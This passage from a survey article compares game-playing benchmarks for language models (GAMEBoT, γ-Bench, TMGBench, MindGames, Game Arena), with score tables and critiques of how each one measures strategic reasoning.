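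RAP's lower overall rating is also weak evidence that it works worse than CoT. In the six games with scores for both methods, GPT-4 averaged 0.61 with RAP and 0.55 with CoT. RAP did better in both social deduction games and in Santorini, and worse in Arctic Scavengers and Sea Battle.

The scores also don't explain why GPT-4 did so badly without CoT. In Air, Land, and Sea, a player can withdraw from a battle, which gives the opponent points. GPT-4 could have lost every match by withdrawing too readily, misunderstanding its cards or planning badly. In Hive, GPT-4 saw the board as an image, while GPT-3.5 got a text description that GPT-4 had written. GPT-3.5 may have scored much better (0.80 versus 0.33) because the text was easier to read than the image.

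### GAMEBoT's sub-questions

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate such causes. It divides each decision into two or three sub-questions with definite answers and uses programs to work out those answers for any position.

The prompt is a tutorial of sorts, with the rules, strategy advice from human guides and, in most games, a worked example. The model answers the sub-questions in order, marking each answer in a fixed format so that the program can find it, and then gives its move. These are GPT-4o's scores:

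| Game | Sub-questions | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Can you take a corner? Where can you place a "wedge" between enemy pieces on the edge? | 0.87, 0.02 |
| Pong | Which way is the ball moving? At what height will it reach your paddle? | 0.95, 0.89 |
| Surround | What is in the four squares next to you? Which moves are possible? Which of them leave at least ten connected free squares? | 0.77, 0.76, 0.10 |
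| Checkers | Which moves make a new king? Which moves lose a piece for nothing? | 0.53, 0.01 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Where can you win at once? Where can your opponent? | 0.66, 0.55 |
| Connect Four | Where can you win at once? Where can your opponent? | 0.25, 0.10 |
| Texas hold'em | What is your starting hand's chance of winning? What is your best hand after the shared cards? | 0.95, 0.75 |
| Negotiation | What is the opponent's offer worth to you? What is your own offer worth to you? | 0.42, 0.46 |

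Lin and colleagues conclude that models manage immediate tactics fairly well but fail at longer planning. The Surround scores fit this conclusion, since most of the stronger models could list their possible moves but none scored above 0.22 on finding a safe path. But the Checkers question about losing a piece requires looking only a couple of moves ahead, and the best score was still 0.03.

Some of the sub-questions are also flawed. The Othello prompt defines a wedge as a move between two "stable" pieces, meaning pieces that can never be flipped. In its example, Black has pieces on C1 and E1, and White plays D1 between them. But White could later play F1 and flip the piece on E1, so that piece isn't stable. No model scored above 0.05 on this question, and the unclear definition may be part of the reason. The first poker question requires no calculation, because the model can look up the winning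 chances in a table in the prompt.

### A turn of Pong

The worked example in the Pong prompt shows how the sub-questions lead to a move. The model controls the right paddle, which is at x = 140 and covers heights 59 to 75. In the last three frames, the ball was at (71, 136), (75, 144) and (79, 152).

Both coordinates are increasing, so the answer to the first sub-question is "right up". For the second, the ball rises 8 units for every 4 it moves to the right, so its path is y = 2x − 6. At x = 140, it would reach a height of 274, but the upper wall is at 176. The ball bounces off the wall at x = 91 and then follows y = −2x + 358, so its height at x = 140 is 78.

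The paddle reaches only to 75, so the model should move it up. The program checks the ball's direction, "right up", and its predicted position, 78, separately from the result of the match. A model that answers "right up" and 274 gets the direction right but leaves out the bounce. A model that answers 78 but moves the paddle down predicts the ball's path correctly but chooses the wrong action.

### Two separate scores

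Each pair of models played 20 matches of each game, with each model going first in half of them. In the six games that end in a win, draw or loss, the *outcome score* is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches. This is the same as GTBench's NRA. In poker and Negotiation, the score is a model's reward divided by the maximum possible reward.

The *step score* is the average over a game's sub-questions, from 0 to 1. Some use accuracy, the share of correct answers. That would be misleading for a question like "Where can you win at once?", because the answer is usually "nowhere", and a model could score well by always answering that. Lin and colleagues use the F1 score for these questions. It combines precision, the share of the listed moves that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct moves that the model listed:

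F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are two winning moves, and a model lists three moves, only one of which wins. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.4.

### Seventeen models

The first two columns are averages over all eight games, and the other columns are outcome scores in four of those games. A dash means the model rarely made a valid move in Checkers, which counts as −0.5 in its average.

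| Model | Steps | Outcome | Tic-Tac-Toe | Pong | Checkers | Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.19 | 0.16 |
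| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-large | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.41 | 0.04 |
| Reka Core | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 | – | 0.12 |
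| Gemini-Pro | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.28 | – | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.05 | −0.29 | – | −0.33 |
| Jamba-1.5-mini | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.38 | – | −0.30 |
| Reka Flash | 0.15 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.25 | – | −0.45 |
| Random player | – | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

GPT-4o had the best outcome score in five games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in Surround and Negotiation, and Llama-3.1-70b ranked first in Tic-Tac-Toe but tied for 13th in poker. With about 340 matches per model and game, the standard error in a win-or-lose game is about 0.05, so the larger changes in rank between games are unlikely to be due to chance.

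The rankings still agree more across games than they did in GTBench. The rank correlation between Tic-Tac-Toe and poker is 0.46 in GAMEBoT, compared with −0.94 for GTBench's six models. GAMEBoT covers a wider range of strengths, from GPT-4o down to models barely better than random play, which makes rankings more similar across games. The poker variants and prompts also differ between the two benchmarks.

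GPT-4o led the other models, but against programs built or trained for Pong, Surround, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, it lost 75 of 80 matches and drew the other five. In Checkers, the random player scored −0.01, ahead of 12 of the 17 models.

### Where the step scores and outcomes disagree

Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between average step scores and average outcomes is 0.90. It is lower in individual games, at 0.86 in Tic-Tac-Toe, 0.74 in Pong and 0.34 in poker.

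Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong but came sixth in the matches. It got the ball's direction right 99% of the time and the height 94% of the time. Lin and colleagues found from the game records that it kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball, although the prompt recommended hitting with the edge. Because the game skips frames, the paddle sometimes couldn't stop exactly on target, so it moved back and forth and occasionally missed.

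The poker results are harder to explain, because misreading a hand did not always lead to a poor result. Llama-3.1-70b sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips, but Gemini-Pro gave the correct hand ranking only 4% of the time and still had the third-best outcome. How much a model bets when it misreads a hand probably matters as much as how often it does so. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were too cautious instead, often folding when they could have stayed in the hand for free.

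Combining the two scores hides such differences. Visual-AI, the group behind the benchmark, averages them on its leaderboard, which gives Gemini-Pro 0.250 in poker and Llama-3.1-405b 0.245. Gemini-Pro won chips but had a step score of 0.10, while the Llama model lost chips but had a step score of 0.68.

### Guided prompts against generic CoT

To test the guided prompt, Lin and colleagues had five models play against copies of themselves that used other prompts, with 20 matches per model and comparison. The totals for the guided prompt are:

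| Opponent's prompt | Tic-Tac-Toe (wins–draws–losses) | Connect Four (wins–draws–losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 69–14–17 | 63–0–37 |
| Generic CoT | 54–22–24 | 58–0–42 |

The guided prompt clearly helped in Tic-Tac-Toe. In one match, Llama-3.1-70b with generic CoT missed an immediate win for its opponent, while the copy with the guided prompt identified that square as a winning move for either side. In Connect Four, the guided prompt's advantage over generic CoT could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's matches split 10–10 between the two prompts.

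The experiment can't show whether the sub-questions themselves improve play, because the guided prompt also contains a lot of strategy advice. The Tic-Tac-Toe prompt, for example, explains how to answer an opening move in the centre or in a corner.

### Finding out why a model lost

GAMEBoT can rule out some explanations for a model's loss that GameBench leaves open. Claude's predictions in Pong were accurate, for example, so misreading the ball's position doesn't explain why it lost. Weak step scores in Connect Four suggest trouble spotting threats, a step that comes before any longer planning.

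A low step score can also mean that the model didn't report its answer properly. In later Connect Four matches, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7–3 and tied o1-preview 8–8, but its F1 score was 0.176, compared with 0.854 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often left out the required answers or gave them in an unclear form. Reporting problems may also have lowered some scores in Negotiation. GPT-4o correctly valued the opponent's offer there only 42% of the time, even though the calculation takes just a few multiplications and additions.

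A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still plan badly, because the sub-questions cover only part of each decision. For instance, none of the poker questions tests when to bluff.

Other researchers test knowledge of the rules outside matches. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) has models predict the position after one or more moves and list the legal moves, so a failure can't be due to a poor choice of strategy. In long games, it may be more useful to find out when a player fell behind. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates each player's chance of winning turn by turn in Civilization V, a strategy game in which a match can last hundreds of turns.

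## γ-Bench and TMGBench: scoring play against game theory

Game theory can provide correct answers for whole decisions, as GAMEBoT's programs do for small questions about a position. γ-Bench and TMGBench score models by how close their choices come to a Nash equilibrium, not by whether they win. γ-Bench uses ten-player games, while TMGBench uses the smallest possible games, in which two players have two choices each.

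Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced γ-Bench, also called GAMA-Bench, in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* The final version appeared in 2025 as *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*. Ten copies of the same model play each of eight games:

| Game | What the players do | What scores 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 2/3 of the Average | Pick a number from 0 to 100; the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | Everyone picks 0 |
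| El Farol Bar | Stay home for 5 points, or go to a bar for 10 points if at most six go and 0 if more do | Exactly six go |
| Divide the Dollar | Ask for a share of 100 coins; nobody gets anything if the requests exceed 100 | Requests total exactly 100 |
| Public Goods Game | Keep 20 tokens or put some in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally | Nobody contributes |
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a costly dish (value 20, price 20) or a cheap one (value 15, price 10), and split the bill | Everyone orders the costly dish |
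| Sealed-Bid Auction | Bid for an item worth up to 200; the winner pays their own bid | Everyone bids 0 |
| Battle Royale | Shoot at each other in turn, with hit rates from 35% to 80% | Everyone aims at the best shot among the others |
| Pirate Game | Vote on the senior pirate's division of 100 coins; a rejected proposer goes overboard | All proposals and votes match the theory |

The first six games last 20 rounds, and the players know this. Huang and colleagues ran every game five times for each of 13 models.

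### From moves to a score

Each game has a formula that converts the distance between the players' choices and the theoretical answer into a score from 0 to 100. In the Public Goods Game, for example, players who contribute an average of 5 of their 20 tokens score 75.

The solution to the Pirate Game takes more steps to work out. A proposal passes with at least half the votes, including the proposer's own, so when two pirates are left, the senior one can keep everything. With three left, the proposer needs one more vote and can buy it for one coin from the pirate who would otherwise get nothing. Extending this reasoning to ten pirates shows that the first proposer should keep 96 coins and give one each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9.

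In one published game, GPT-3.5's first pirate demanded all 100 coins. In theory, the proposer should keep 96 and give one to each of four others, so the proposal's total distance from the theory was 8. The others threw that pirate overboard, and then the second, whose proposal had a distance of 6. The third pirate proposed keeping 50 coins and giving 44 to the most junior pirate and one to each of the rest. Everyone accepted this proposal, which had a distance of 94.

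The average distance is 36 out of 200, which earns 41 of the 50 points for proposals. The voters made the theoretically correct choice 19 times out of 24, which earns 39.6 of the other 50 points, for a total of 80.6. Measured by distance, the two proposals whose proposers were killed were 96% and 97% correct, and the one that everybody accepted was 53% correct.

The auction formula calculates the average percentage by which bids fall below the bidder's value, so it doesn't measure distance from equilibrium. Bidding nothing would score 100. With ten bidders and evenly distributed values, the equilibrium is to bid 90% of one's value, which scores 10.

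Battle Royale has a similar problem. In one example, Huang and colleagues criticise a player for shooting at the strongest opponent instead of missing on purpose, but the formula counts that shot as correct.

### Scores by model and game

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8b | Llama-3.1-70b | Mixtral-8x22b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 2/3 | 63 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 86 | 84 | 84 |
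| El Farol Bar | 69 | 23 | 70 | 37 | 76 | 60 | 39 |
| Divide the Dollar | 69 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 56 | 87 | 79 |
| Public Goods | 39 | 89 | 91 | 100 | 20 | 91 | 84 |
| Diner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 11 | 36 | 59 | 48 | 80 |
| Auction | 13 | 24 | 21 | 27 | 37 | 16 | 13 |
| Battle Royale | 29 | 87 | 67 | 81 | 36 | 78 | 36 |
| Pirate Game | 72 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| Average | 44.4 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 62.4 |

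Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average of the 13 models, but with five runs each, its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8b had the highest auction score because it bid furthest below the equilibrium. An older version of GPT-3.5 scored 10.3, almost exactly the equilibrium figure, and ranked near the bottom.

In both the Public Goods Game and the Diner's Dilemma, the selfish choice earns a player more whatever the others do, so a model that understood this should do well in both. But across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two games is −0.20. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89 in the Public Goods Game and 1 in the Diner's Dilemma. Huang and colleagues attribute this to caution about spending, which leads GPT-4 to keep its tokens in the first game and order the cheap dish in the second. Its high Public Goods score is therefore poor evidence of strategic reasoning.

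GPT-4 Turbo also stayed home too often in the El Farol game, according to Huang and colleagues, who recommend going to the bar with a probability of 60%. Ten players who follow this advice independently often miss the target of six and score only about 80 on average. Players who toss a coin score about 75, roughly as much as the best model.

Following the advice also earns players little more than staying home, about 5.1 points on average compared with 5, because everyone at the bar gets nothing if seven or more go. If attendance was always too low, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 23 corresponds to about 14% of players going. That would give an average of about 5.7 points per player, more than under the recommended strategy, even though the model's score is much lower.

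### Robustness, changed rules and CoT

Huang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as robust because its average score varied little over repeated runs and temperatures. But its results in single games depended heavily on wording. Five versions of the Diner's Dilemma prompt gave scores from 0 to 57. Temperature mattered more for Llama-3.1-70b, which scored 64 in the El Farol game at temperature 1 but 7 at temperature 0. One likely reason is that at temperature 0, copies of the model tend to make the same choice, so they can't split into six that go to the bar and four that stay home.

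GPT-3.5 often didn't adjust when the rules changed. It went to the bar about half the time whatever the capacity, and contributed similar amounts to the pot even when contributions returned nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 in the Public Goods Game at every multiplier tested, from 0 to 4. But contributing nothing is correct at all of them, so a model that never contributes would also score 100. Contributing would be the better choice with a multiplier above 10, a case the scoring formula allows for but the published tests don't include.

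CoT prompting raised GPT-3.5's average from 45.9 to 57.9, a much larger gain than in GTBench. Most of the gain came from the Diner's Dilemma, where the score rose from 4.0 to 82.5. Without that game, the average gain is 2.5 points. In the auction, CoT lowered the score from 14.6 to 5.3, but both scores are about equally far from the equilibrium value of 10.

The large gain also made the diners worse off. Each diner gains 5 points after paying if everyone orders the cheap dish, and nothing if everyone orders the costly one. With CoT, the average gain per diner fell from 4.8 points to 0.9.

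### The 144 small games

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers all 144 types of game in which two players each have two choices and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). There are 24 possible rankings per player, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of either player's two choices doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times among these combinations, which leaves 576/4 = 144 types.

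Of the 144 games, 108 have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none, counting only equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In every game with one equilibrium, at least one player has a *dominant* choice, which is better whatever the other does, and the other player only has to find the best reply to it.

The model doesn't play. It gets the payoffs as a "spectator" and lists the outcomes it expects, or returns an empty list. Wang and colleagues ask each question four times and report three measures:

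- *Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the list of equilibria exactly.
- *Inconsistency* is the average squared difference between how often the model names each outcome and how often it should.
- *Bias* makes the same comparison between a game and its mirror image, in which the players have swapped roles.

These are the results in percent, with direct prompting in the first column and CoT in the rest:

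| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy | Inconsistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 99 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 99 | 98 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini | 93 | 93 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 21 | 86 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 80 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 80 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 74 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 13 | 54 | 15.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 34 | 17.9 | 30.2 |
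| Llama-3.1-8b | 19 | 23 | 31.2 | 47.6 |

When they answered directly, several models did no better than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helped every model that wasn't already trained to reason. This makes sense because finding an equilibrium here takes a short, fixed procedure that compares a few small numbers.

### Stories and chains of games

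To make memorised answers less useful, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five stories around each set of payoffs, and people checked the results. The stories cover 20 topics, such as business and ecology. Several models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, were less accurate with the stories than without them. In games without an equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to less than a quarter of its previous level.

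Mistakes in the stories may explain part of this. In the printed example, Sarah owns a small coffee shop and Mark a large chain. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Sarah should cut her prices whatever Mark does. But the list of Sarah's preferences swaps two outcomes, so that she does better by keeping her prices steady if Mark doesn't expand, which changes the equilibrium. The story's main text follows the original payoffs, so a model given both the text and the list would get contradictory information.

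Wang and colleagues also combined games. A model solves three, five or ten games, either one after another (sequential) or all at once (parallel), and has to get all of them right. Accuracy fell as the number of games rose, partly because each added game is another chance to fail. A model that solves 93% of single games would get all ten right only 48% of the time, even if the longer task didn't make any of the games harder.

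In the nested version, the outcome of a preliminary game can remove one of a player's choices in a more important game. The model has to recognise when a player should accept a worse result in the preliminary game to keep that choice. The four models tested did reasonably well, but each had only 20 runs.

### Reasoning about the other player

Two further prompts ask the model to take each player's perspective in turn. The *first-order* prompt asks what the other player will do. The *second-order* prompt adds that the other player may be reasoning about its opponent in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of equilibria, and the last column is the average weighted by the number of games in each group.

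| Model | Prompt | None | One | Two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CoT | 35 | 92 | 54 | 80 |
| | First-order | 43 | 95 | 50 | 83 |
| | Second-order | 32 | 92 | 53 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CoT | 86 | 89 | 18 | 80 |
| | First-order | 68 | 92 | 47 | 84 |
| | Second-order | 47 | 90 | 33 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | CoT | 25 | 72 | 71 | 66 |
| | First-order | 25 | 100 | 47 | 84 |
| | Second-order | 18 | 99 | 68 | 85 |
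| Llama-3.1-70b | CoT | 8 | 66 | 25 | 53 |
| | First-order | 3 | 50 | 69 | 46 |
| | Second-order | 24 | 60 | 13 | 50 |

(For GPT-4o mini with CoT, the breakdown implies 66%, although the main results give 74%.)

GPT-4o and Claude had the same overall accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, but Claude was much better at recognising that a game had no equilibrium, while GPT-4o was much better at finding both equilibria when there were two.

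The first-order prompt suits games with one equilibrium, because a model that predicts what the player with a dominant choice will do has nearly solved the game. The prompt can mislead in games without an equilibrium, where each prediction leads to a new reply and the reasoning never settles. This may be why Claude's accuracy in those games fell from 86% to 68% with the first-order prompt and to 47% with the second-order prompt.

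A perfect solver would treat mirror-image games alike, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't when there was no equilibrium. They tended to name one diagonal pair of outcomes in a game and the wrong pair for its mirror image. Two printed answers from GPT-4o mini suggest why. One of the games has these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| A2 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |

The model correctly works out every best reply. It then names A1–B2 and A2–B1 as equilibria, although in both cases only B has made the best reply and A would want to switch. In the mirror image, the model again names the two outcomes in which B has made the best reply. It seems to have checked only whether B would want to switch, which would explain the asymmetry. Changing the order of the players in the perspective prompts didn't remove the pattern.

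### Is equilibrium the right standard?

An equilibrium choice is guaranteed to be a best reply only if the other players also choose theirs. In the guessing game, the equilibrium choice of 0 usually loses against real people. This equilibrium assumes that everyone is rational and everyone knows it, as *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) states explicitly.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategizing with AI* by having models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 play against the kinds of people who had taken part in earlier experiments. The models guessed lower than the original participants had. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lose by playing "too smart". γ-Bench's formula would still give their guesses higher scores than the winning guesses.

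The best guess depends on the opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people choose 0 more often against language models than against other people. With two players, though, 0 is a safe choice against anyone, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. Equilibrium is therefore a fair standard in the two-player game, but Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the models recognised that 0 was safe.

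Huang and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-4o. It chose 0 when told that the others would always choose 0. When told that they would choose at random, it should have answered about 33, but its choices also looked random. That second result is clearer evidence of a reasoning failure than a low score in the main benchmark, because the prompt specified what the others would do.

A low score can also reflect a different aim. In the Public Goods Game, each player ends a round with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 40 if everyone contributes everything. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) measured how selfish play affects earnings in groups of four over ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of the reasoning model o1 contributed much less and earned 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o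 by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions.

The choice of standard affects γ-Bench's ranking. If the Public Goods Game and the Diner's Dilemma were scored by the group's earnings instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall from first place to fifth and GPT-4o would come first. Mixtral-8x22b would drop from 62.4 points to 46.5.

Huang and colleagues defend equilibrium as a measurable standard for comparing decisions, and their prompts partly justify this. Players in the Public Goods Game are told to maximise their own tokens, so contributing out of generosity doesn't follow the instructions. The known number of rounds also weakens the case for cooperating to encourage others. A selfish player has no reason to contribute in round 20, the last round, because no later reward can follow. If everyone expects this, contributing in round 19 is pointless too, and the same reasoning extends back to the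 first round.

But this argument again assumes that the others reason the same way. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* criticises tests that only check for equilibrium play as circular, because they assume the perfect rationality they are supposed to evaluate. GTBench's regret measure has a related weakness, since it favours betrayal in a repeated game. *Economics Arena for Large Language Models* partly avoids these problems by reporting closeness to equilibrium and winning separately.

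TMGBench is less open to these objections because the model analyses the game from outside and is told that both players want to maximise their own payoffs. Its answer key is still debatable for games without a fixed equilibrium. The question printed for nested games requires the model to list the "most possible" combinations, or to give an empty list if all are equally possible. In the game above, treating the ranks as actual payoffs gives an equilibrium in which A picks A2 and B picks B1, each three-quarters of the time. A2–B1 then occurs in nine games out of sixteen, but a model that names it as the most likely outcome gets no credit.

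## MindGames and Game Arena: live tournaments across several games

γ-Bench and TMGBench need a theoretical answer to compare each choice with. A tournament doesn't, because a player only has to beat whoever else enters. MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and Game Arena both ran tournaments in several games at once, and their organisers seem to draw opposite conclusions. The MindGames organisers doubt that a leaderboard across games measures any one ability, while Game Arena publishes exactly such a leaderboard.

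### The MindGames competition

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. An agent could be any program that reads and writes text. Most relied on a language model, but one team used language models only to train a small network with 6.8 million parameters.

| Game | Players | What they do | After an invalid action |
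|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide 20 units among three fields; most fields wins the round, most of nine rounds wins the match | A second one in a row loses the match |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Chat, then cooperate with or defect against each opponent, for five rounds | It counts as cooperation |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give a one-word clue to several words on the board, which a teammate then guesses | An illegal clue loses the match |
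| Secret Mafia | 6 | Two mafia members secretly eliminate players at night; everyone votes on a suspect by day | A second invalid vote in a row eliminates the player |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, only the player with the highest total wins. In each pair, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. With three players, a player who always defects can lose. If A defects against everyone, while B and C defect against A but cooperate with each other, A earns 2 points a round and the others earn 4 each.

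Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames formed one track and Secret Mafia another. Each track had a division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an unlimited division. From July to October 2025, teams could test and resubmit their agents on an open ladder. Some agents inflated their ratings there by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. For the final stage, from 24 October to 10 November, the organisers reset the ratings, froze the submissions and matched them mostly against each other. The competition produced 29,571 games, with 25,307 on the open ladder and 4,264 in the final stage.

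The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system that also works for teams and for games with more than two players. It describes each agent's skill with a mean, initially 25, and a standard deviation, initially 8.3. A surprising result moves the mean further than an expected one, and the standard deviation shrinks as results accumulate.

Many of the agents were specialized for the games they played. The team In2AI won both divisions of the three-game track with Qwen3-8B, a small open model it had trained by reinforcement learning on these games. In the unlimited division it scored 38.0, just ahead of GPT-5 with game-specific prompts at 37.1. The standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so the two were effectively tied. In2AI also entered many variants of its model, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score.

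### Five agents in three games

The small-model division has final results for five agents in all three games of the first track. The table gives their TrueSkill ratings, with the share of games won in brackets.

| Agent | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 (87%) | 39.3 (98%) | 26.6 (57%) | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 (62%) | 25.1 (18%) | 23.5 (41%) | 26.8 |
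| RLGaming | 29.8 (48%) | 19.3 (2%) | 28.2 (58%) | 25.8 |
| Corleone | 17.4 (40%) | 29.0 (47%) | 26.7 (51%) | 24.4 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 (1%) | 18.9 (7%) | 25.5 (41%) | 16.6 |

The rank correlation is 0.70 between Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.10 between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and −0.10 between Blotto and Codenames. With only five agents, none of these figures means much. The Codenames ratings are also uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points each, so even the gap between first and last place is only about twice its standard error.

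RLGaming's results are harder to explain by luck. It won 117 of 243 matches at Blotto but only 5 of 257 at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its developers reported that their trained agents tended to defect against everyone, which is how player A loses in the example above.

The overall score is a plain average of the three ratings. The Blotto ratings span 31 points and the Codenames ratings only 5, so Blotto has far more influence on the final order. Averaging the ranks instead would move STARS from second place to fourth.

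### Matches decided by invalid moves

The organisers consider the rankings for Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma the most trustworthy. This seems right for the top three Blotto agents, which forfeited none of their 446 matches, but not for the agents at the bottom of the Blotto table.

Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 Blotto matches through invalid moves. The other four agents received 77 forfeits in total, of which 71 went to Corleone and 1, 2 and 3 went to the others. Corleone won 73 matches in all, so it won only about two of the 112 matches that its opponents didn't forfeit. Its 40% win rate comes almost entirely from meeting Odyssean so often. Odyssean's rating of 5.5 reflects its inability to write valid moves in this game and is almost no evidence of how well it would have divided its units.

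The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors only because the software counts an unreadable decision as cooperation. An agent that often got the format wrong would therefore seem cooperative and lose to defectors.

In Codenames, illegal clues ended 82% of the games on the open ladder and 39% in the final stage. The usual mistake was a clue that gave away a word on the board. Of the 74 games the five small agents played among themselves, 43 ended this way. STARS had its model write code to filter out illegal clues but still forfeited 17 of its 69 games.

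Some of these forfeits also made other agents lose the match. The 43 illegal clues appear 129 times in the counts of opponents' errors, or three times each. Each game had three other players, so the counts must include the offending agent's teammate, who shares the loss. An agent's Codenames rating therefore depends partly on its teammates.

Errors affected Secret Mafia the most. RLGaming's agent, which came first among the small models, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. One lower-ranked agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Games that ended because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound", because an agent can rise in the rankings just by outlasting opponents that fail.

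From this, *MINDGAMES* concludes that live leaderboards "do not measure a single stable construct across environments". The error counts support this well as a claim about the ratings, since each rating reflects both strategy and the ability to produce valid output, in proportions that differ from game to game. They are weaker evidence that strategic skill itself varies between games, because the errors hide much of the strategy.

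### Game Arena's ten games

Game Arena is a better test of this second claim. Plomecka and colleagues report on 147,015 matches played by 39 general-purpose models: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, eight from Google and five from xAI.

| Game | What the players do | Matches | Elo gap, best to worst | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the king | 8,838 | 1,648 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
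| Checkers | Capture or block all enemy pieces | 9,470 | 1,375 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Four in a Row | Line up four discs | 15,256 | 995 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines and close boxes | 12,020 | 907 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Lines of Action | Join all of one's pieces into one group | 9,928 | 1,274 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones | 12,314 | 544 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
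| Poker | Play 100 hands of two-player Texas hold'em | 29,932 | 439 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Bargaining | Divide books, hats and basketballs of privately known value | 28,326 | 317 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Word Association | Give and guess clues in teams of two, as in Codenames | 9,612 | 706 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Coin Game | Collect the right coins with a teammate, without communicating | 11,319 | 514 | GPT-5.5 |

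In the two team games, copies of the same model play together, so a model can't lose because of a weaker teammate, as it can in MindGames.

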